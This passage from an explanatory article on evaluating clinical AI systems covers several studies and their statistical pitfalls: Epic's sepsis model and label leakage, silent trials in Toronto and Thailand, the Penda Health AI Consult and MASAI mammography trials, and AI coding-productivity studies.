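
Many of those 843 patients did not need the alert, because doctors gave all but 183 of them timely antibiotics. About 60% of the patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics, but roughly 680 did not. Altogether, about 870 septic patients did not get antibiotics in time, and the model flagged about one in five of them. An Epic spokesperson, quoted by TechTarget, said the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise and whom clinicians might otherwise miss. By that standard, 183 of the 6,971 flags were useful, or one in 38. That could still be worthwhile if checking a patient takes a minute, but probably not if it takes half an hour.

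Epic disputed the study's conclusions and said that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. But Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, note that Michigan's threshold of 6 is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have missed more cases and could not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

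### What counts as sepsis

The more serious disagreement was about what the model should have predicted. No single test can show whether a patient has sepsis, so analysts have to write a rule that a computer can apply to the records. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team counted patients who either met surveillance criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or had a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other.

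Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. Singh's main objection was that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran the second version of Epic's model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and compared its scores with three standard definitions, using the same 198,494 hospital visits each time. The last column uses a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

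| Definition and main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could correctly report an AUC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model by using different definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC but a much lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, largely because fewer than half as many cases meet its criteria.

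All three definitions are imperfect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that Sepsis-3 includes only patients whose doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed therefore counts as not having sepsis, and if the model flags that patient, the analyst records a false alarm. Doctors can find such errors by reading the full notes of some patients whom the model flagged but who did not meet the definition, though this is slow.

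The choice of patients can matter even more than the definition. About 68% of the Mass General Brigham visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits. The higher figure is more relevant for alerting emergency doctors, who see everybody, and the lower one for alerting ward nurses.

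### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

A patient's score changes throughout the day, so analysts also have to decide which scores to count. They often take the highest score before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. This can credit the model with detecting sepsis that the doctor had already recognized.

Suppose a woman arrives at 8:00 with a fever. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:15 her score jumps, because the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. At noon a blood result shows organ damage, and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The analyst records a correct prediction made nearly two hours ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer. Jenna Wiens, who worked on Kamran's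 study, suspects that some of the data in Epic's model reflect clinicians' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

To test this, Kamran and colleagues calculated the first version's accuracy on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan three times, with an earlier cut-off each time. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test (which doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

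| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria, so the middle row still includes many scores from after a doctor suspected sepsis. When the researchers removed those scores, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, almost the same as the 4.9% among all patients, so staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

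Leakage explains only part of the drop, because a model also has less data early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Between the last two cut-offs, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model depended on the orders.

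The AUC of 0.47 may have fallen slightly below 0.5 because the researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. If a doctor orders tests in the second hour, that patient has only two hours of scores, whereas someone who never needs those tests has a whole stay in which to reach a high one. The result therefore doesn't mean that high scores are a sign of good health.

### The second version

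Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

They compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The second version did better at every site. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the first.

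Leakage seems to be a smaller problem too. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only the scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before treatment, but their evidence is weaker. Under Sepsis-3, they dated the onset from the culture or the antibiotics, so counting only the scores before either order excludes very few. When they counted only the scores before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of precision improved.

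The comparison between the two versions may also favour the second, which was alerting staff while the first ran in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, they make it more likely that the alert will be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change at any site, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

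### How many alerts would staff get?

A hospital can use a few figures to estimate how many alerts to expect. In four months of testing the second version, Michigan had 1,345 encounters with sepsis and 31,297 without. At the threshold that caught 60% of the cases, the model wrongly flagged about 17% of the other patients. That gives about 807 correct flags and 5,320 false ones, or about 51 newly flagged patients a day, about seven of whom had sepsis.

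These figures leave out the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. The model can't score such patients reliably, so an alert would not help them, whatever threshold the hospital chose.

A lower threshold catches more cases, but each extra case brings more false alarms. The counts below, derived from the published Mass General Brigham rates, show how many.

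| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged | about 42,100 | about 17,500 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | about 4,800 | about 3,500 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 20% |

At a threshold of 9, staff check about nine patients for each real case. This average understates the extra work of using 9 instead of the higher threshold, because staff check about 24,600 more patients to find 1,300 more cases, or about 19 for each additional case.

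Those estimates count each patient once, but a model that updates every 15 minutes can flag the same patient many times. In the 2021 Michigan study, staff who rechecked a patient at every high score would have made 109 checks for each case of sepsis that began within the next four hours. Healthcare Innovation gives a figure of 15 if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, but the study's totals work out to about eight.

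Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting at three hospitals near Boston. They used the second version of Epic's model without retraining it on local records. When they counted each hospitalisation once, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each correct one. They then checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. By that measure, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

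Part of the difference arises because the first method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, so it doesn't count false alarms earlier in their stay. The second method is also stricter in that it compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, doesn't improve the model's result.

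Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to avoid overloading their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones. A hospital should test the exact alerting rule it plans to use, including any muting.

### Running the model silently

Testing a model on past records can give it information it would not have had at the time. The records may list a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, even if the result reached the computer hours later, and staff may have corrected mistakes since. In a silent trial, the model runs live before anyone acts on its output, so it has only the data that have already arrived. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that a silent trial can also help a hospital choose thresholds and find out whether the model fits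 its workflow.

The Mass General Brigham study was a silent trial. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes from live records, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Nobody changed the model during the five and a half months of the trial. A team that adjusts a model halfway through is testing two models and may have too few cases to judge either. Afterwards, the researchers used computer rules to identify who had had sepsis, and checked those rules against 35 randomly chosen patient records. When people judge the outcome themselves, they should not see the model's score, because it could influence them.

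Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should also write down what would justify going live. For example, it might require the model to catch at least 60% of cases with no more than 30 alerts a day, and to produce 95% of its scores within ten minutes of new data arriving. Without a rule like this, a team that has spent a year on a model can usually find some threshold or group of patients that makes the results look good enough.

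The rule also affects how long the trial has to last. If a model has sensitivity p in a sample of n septic patients, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a sensitivity of 60% and 100 septic patients, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 5,000 patients to get those 100 cases. To halve the margin, it needs four times as many patients, or about 20,000.

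### A silent trial that caught a failure

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. The condition can clear up without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model estimates from an ultrasound image whether a kidney is obstructed, which could spare some children painful tests.

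The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, held out for testing. It fell to 0.50 in a silent trial from August to December 2020 because the model classed every kidney as obstructed, giving it 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. The team had set a target of 90% sensitivity, so this useless model would have passed a rule for going live that required nothing else.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys affected. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem turned out to be the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team also saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. More testing on the original images would not have exposed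 this fault, because they were all JPEGs.

The team had used the silent trial's images to find the solution, so the 0.85 was not an independent result. It retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. Of the 711 kidney images in that trial, 75 showed an obstruction. The model flagged about 73 images correctly and 293 wrongly, so only about one flag in five was right.

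Those 75 images also came from only 28 children, so they provide less evidence than images from 75 separate patients would. A common rule of thumb is that when a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. So even if the model had missed none of the 28 children, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%.

Few teams have published silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. By comparison, Dutta and colleagues say that researchers have reported thousands of models for sepsis alone. Most of the 75 articles reported metrics such as AUC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians on site had found, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would use the system. According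 to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), silent trials still have no formal guidelines, although an international group that includes some of the reviewers is working on them.

### Watching people use the system

Even a well-run silent trial can't show whether nurses will trust an alert, or what they will do when it conflicts with their own judgement. A hospital can learn some of this in a small live test, with observers on site and a specialist checking each result. Google did this in Thailand with a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

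For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. The system did not grade photographs that were too blurred or dark, which were common in some clinics because of the lighting. Beede and colleagues found that it rejected more than a fifth of the images and that slow internet connections delayed uploads. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that network problems also led clinics to reschedule appointments, which caused hardship for patients.

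A silent trial could have counted the rejected images and timed the uploads if clinics took and sent the photographs as they would in normal use. It would not have shown how the rejections affected nurses and patients. At first, the study's rules required a referral to an eye specialist for every patient with an ungradable image. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes nurses' frustration when they disagreed with the system about whether an image was usable, and the travel, missed work and worry that an unnecessary referral could cause. The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed the image and the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was necessary.

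An accuracy figure can hide how much it matters what a clinic does with people whose images are unusable. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have serious disease, and a fifth of both the sick and the healthy have unusable images. With 91% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the system correctly flags about 73 of the 80 sick people it can grade and wrongly flags about 36 healthy ones. If the clinic sends everyone with an unusable image home, it finds 73 of the 100 sick people. If it refers them all, it finds 93, but referrals rise from 109 to 309. An accuracy study that leaves out unusable images would report 91% sensitivity in both cases.

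The system was accurate when it could grade the images. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The clinics received the system's recommendations immediately, and retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. Beede adds that the system helped nurses identify disease immediately and with confidence, so patients got quicker referrals.

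The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines people with signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so it does not show how many referrals were due to the photographs. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes the clinic could not photograph. A commentary on the results, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators among the unsolved difficulties.

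## How do field trials show whether the advice improves decisions and outcomes?

A hospital needs a field trial to show whether patients do better because of a sepsis alert, since neither a silent trial nor a small live test can show this. In a field trial, chance usually decides which patients' nurses see the alert. With enough patients, the two groups will be about equally old and equally ill, and similar even in ways nobody recorded. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the alert is the likely cause.

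### What to randomise, and what to count

The hospital could randomise patients, so that the software shows the alert for half of them and hides it for the rest. But the same nurses would look after both groups. If a nurse learns from the alert to take sudden confusion seriously, she will do so for control patients too. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes the benefit look smaller than it is. Suppose the alert cuts the rate of bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5%, but a fifth of the control patients get the same benefit indirectly. The control group's rate drops to 1.9%, and the trial needs about 50% more patients to detect the smaller difference.

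Randomising nurses or doctors reduces this problem, because each works either with the alert or without it. Colleagues may still pass on what they have learned, which randomising whole hospitals prevents. But few trials can recruit many hospitals, and with only a handful in each group, one group can easily end up with the better-run hospitals by chance.

Researchers can't blind the people who work with an alert, because those people know they have it. Researchers can often keep patients from knowing which group they are in, and should keep the people who judge outcomes from knowing too. A doctor deciding whether a treatment failed might be more lenient after learning that an AI had checked it.

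Researchers also have to choose an outcome. Errors in medical notes are common, so a few thousand visits can reveal a change in them. Deaths in primary care are so rare that a trial might need a hundred thousand patients to detect a change. Two studies of one tool in the same Kenyan clinics measured both errors (a proxy outcome) and what happened to patients.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of medical training see most patients. Its AI Consult tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks a clinician's notes during the visit. When the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

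Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, Penda ran the model but hid the output, as in a silent trial. This showed which alerts those clinicians would have received.

A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

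These effects reflect both the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left serious (red) alerts unresolved at about the same rate as the control group, who couldn't see them. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

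The physicians rated written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only a little more often than expected by chance. Their agreement on whether there was a treatment error scored 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, but longer notes could have influenced all the raters in the same direction. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians.

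The evidence about patient outcomes was much weaker. Penda called patients eight days after the visit and reached fewer than 40%. Of those seen by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading measure of its quality. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

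### The same tool, judged by what happened to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial whose main outcome was patients' health. Between April and July 2025, researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians then decided which cases were failures. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

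Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so it suggests about a quarter fewer failures with the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher. Neither result is statistically significant.

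The notes improved again. When the physicians rated 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with AI Consult were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. More specific checks of care did not show the same improvement. Clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 46% in the control group. Prescribing of malaria drugs and treatment of high blood pressure also did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of these checks covered few patients and could have missed a modest benefit, but they provide no evidence that better-rated plans meant better prescribing.

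### How the raw and adjusted results came to disagree

The two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the AI group's overall failure rate will be higher even if the tool helps.

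An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 20 of 500 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 9 of 900 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 fail (2.1%) |

Patients whose clinician has the AI do better by a quarter within each clinic, but they do worse in the combined figures because most of them went to the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic removes the reversal by comparing patients within the same clinic.

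Something similar probably happened at Penda. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed. Each group had only about 100 failures, so a few clinicians with unusually ill patients could shift the raw rates. The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model. The reported estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the model calculates the estimates together and pulls each one towards the overall average.

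Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by balancing the groups within each clinic from the start, as Penda did in the 2025 study. They should also report both results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates for treatment failure, so a reader might conclude that the tool made patients slightly worse off.

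### What clinicians did with the advice

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

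At most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who ignored an alert. The other 484 or more came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice, so the most common problem seems to have been acting on only some of what a sound alert recommended. Some of these choices may have been more reasonable than they looked, because a record may not mention, for example, that a patient couldn't afford a test.

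Improving uptake might therefore help, but even perfect uptake might not change outcomes much. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A better treatment plan makes little difference to these patients.

Contamination between the groups may also have hidden some of the benefit. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The trial also began enrolling patients four days after the 2025 study ended. Unless the new randomization kept clinicians in their old groups, about half of the clinicians who had just spent weeks using AI Consult would have joined the control group. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid red alerts, as the share of their visits with an initial red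 alert fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians who then lost access may have kept those habits.

### How many patients would be enough?

To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per group. Detecting a fall half as large, from 2% to 1.5%, takes about 10,800 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

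The formula treats every patient as a separate piece of evidence. In a trial that randomises clinicians, patients who see the same clinician tend to have slightly more similar outcomes than patients who see different ones. If each clinician has m patients and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, the required number has to be multiplied by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 2026 trial had about 91 patients per clinician, so even a small ρ matters.

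| ρ | Design effect | Patients per group to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | about 10,800 |
| 0.0056 | 1.5 | about 16,200 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | about 20,500 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | about 59,400 |

The researchers planned for treatment failures to fall from 2% to 1%, with a design effect of 1.5 and the loss of 10% of patients. The formula then gives a total of about 7,700 patients. They aimed for 9,000, so the trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures. But a halving was optimistic for a tool that had reduced errors by 13% to 16% in the earlier study.

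If AI Consult really lowered failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, excludes a halving of failures (about 0.49) but includes both a reduction of a quarter and no effect. So AI Consult probably did not have a very large short-term benefit, but the trial can't establish whether it had a useful one.

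Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians would not have solved the problem, because each additional patient of the same clinician adds less information than the last. With ρ at 0.0056 and about 51 clinicians per group, even an unlimited number of patients would provide only as much information as about 9,100 independent patients in each group, fewer than the 10,800 needed. To reach that number, Penda would have had to bring in clinicians from elsewhere.

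Showing whether the AI advice reduces hospital admissions and deaths would require a much larger trial. This trial recorded 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 55,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering. An estimate the researchers had commissioned also came to more than 100,000 patients in total, and they decided not to extend the trial.

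### Counting the cancers that screening missed

A Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled that many people. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and the trial tested whether software could select the ones that needed a second reader. The software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for the riskier images, marks on suspicious areas.

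*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which the hospital's image system randomised each woman after her images had been taken, so neither she nor the person operating the machine knew her group. The radiologists did know, and they read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Contamination is a smaller worry here than at Penda, because a mark on one woman's mammogram doesn't help anyone read the next woman's. Since the same radiologists read for both groups, differences in their skill largely cancel out.

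The number of cancers found would not have been enough to show that AI support helped women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding one leads to unnecessary treatment. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without. Some in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, never become dangerous. Lång and colleagues were concerned that the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, compared with 38 in the control group.

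The researchers therefore made interval cancers the main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. If one reader misses dangerous tumours that two would have caught, many of them will later be diagnosed as interval cancers. Finding more harmless tumours doesn't lower the count, because those tumours would not have caused symptoms. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found by screening. Their number is still a proxy for deaths, but a much closer one than the number of cancers detected. However, researchers have to wait two years for the result.

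*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the 105,934 women in the full trial. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the number of readings is for the first 80,033 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
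|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, with no increase in false alarms. The rise in sensitivity needs more careful interpretation, because roughly two thirds of it comes from finding more cancers, whether or not they were dangerous, and a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The table implies that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

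Adding the interval cancers gives about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have produced groups with similar numbers of tumours, so most of the extra 65 are probably either harmless cancers or cancers found early that the control group will discover later. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will provide a better test, because the control group's total should catch up if the AI mainly found cancers early.

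### What a non-inferiority result establishes

Penda's trial tested for superiority, meaning whether patients did better with the tool. MASAI mainly tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin set in advance. A non-inferiority test makes sense when the new method has another advantage. If one radiologist with AI support is about as safe as two without it, the screening programme saves a lot of scarce labour. AI Consult did not replace any staff, so Penda had less reason to be satisfied with equal outcomes.

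Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the saving in radiologists' work. At the control group's rate, that would be about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the saving, and this trial would not satisfy someone who thought women should accept an increase of at most 10%.

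The ratio of interval cancer rates in the AI group to those in the control group was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its target, which required the upper limit to be below 1.20. By the usual approximation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the limit above that margin. The 95% interval was wide because there were so few interval cancers in total. As a result, the AI group needed about 11% fewer interval cancers than the control group to pass, and it had 12% fewer.

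The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says AI support reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present those differences as descriptive, without claiming they are statistically reliable.

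Mistakes such as contamination make the groups in a trial more alike, which makes superiority harder to show and non-inferiority easier. A carelessly run non-inferiority trial can therefore succeed because too few people received the new method. This was not a serious problem in MASAI, where the software scored more than 99% of the women's images in the interim analysis.

A superiority trial that finds no significant difference does not show non-inferiority. Penda's upper limit of 1.08 would have met MASAI's margin, but meeting a margin chosen after seeing the data would be weak evidence of non-inferiority. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports no sign of harm from AI Consult, but warns against treating the similar results as evidence of equal safety.

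### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software companies can easily randomise access to AI tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments at three companies that gave a random subset of developers an early AI code-completion tool. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the tool had an effect, but completed tasks are a proxy for usable software.

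In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a non-randomised study of more than 100,000 developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further towards the finished product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the year before, because many people in a current comparison group might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the estimated increases about five to seven months after adoption.

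| Measure of output | Autocomplete tools | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Releases of software | 10% | 20% |

The increase shrinks at each step towards a release. Without agents that work on their own, commits rise by about 140% and releases by about 30%. Including those agents brings the rise in commits to about 180%, but the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases.

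Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers attribute the gap to reviewing, testing and releasing code, which people still have to do and which AI has sped up much less. Some of the gap may also be a delay, because the effect on releases built up gradually. The figures are less certain than those from a randomized trial, because developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is well below the 109% for AI agents, but it suggests that part of the measured increase could have happened anyway.

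A software release is also a proxy, because people may not use the software. The researchers examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The share of new apps with almost no users rose. The researchers can't tell from the data whether these apps are worse or whether people haven't found them yet.

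## Will a result hold in another place or for the next version of the model?

A field trial measures what a system did for particular people and places, with the model that was running at the time. A hospital that reads about a successful trial elsewhere has different patients and staff, and the vendor may have replaced the model before the results came out. The hospital has to judge how much of the result applies to its own patients and staff and to the current model.

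### What has to match

The mix of cases matters because an AI system rarely helps everyone equally. If the benefit differs between groups, then

average effect = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × effect in the group)

A hospital with a different mix gets a different average, even if the effect within each group is the same.

Usual practice matters because a trial compares the AI with what people would have done without it. The invented sepsis alert described earlier saved one life per 1,000 patients at a hospital where doctors were already treating 12 of the 18 septic patients it flagged. The same alert, with the same response from doctors, would save a third as many lives at a hospital where they were already treating 16 of the 18.

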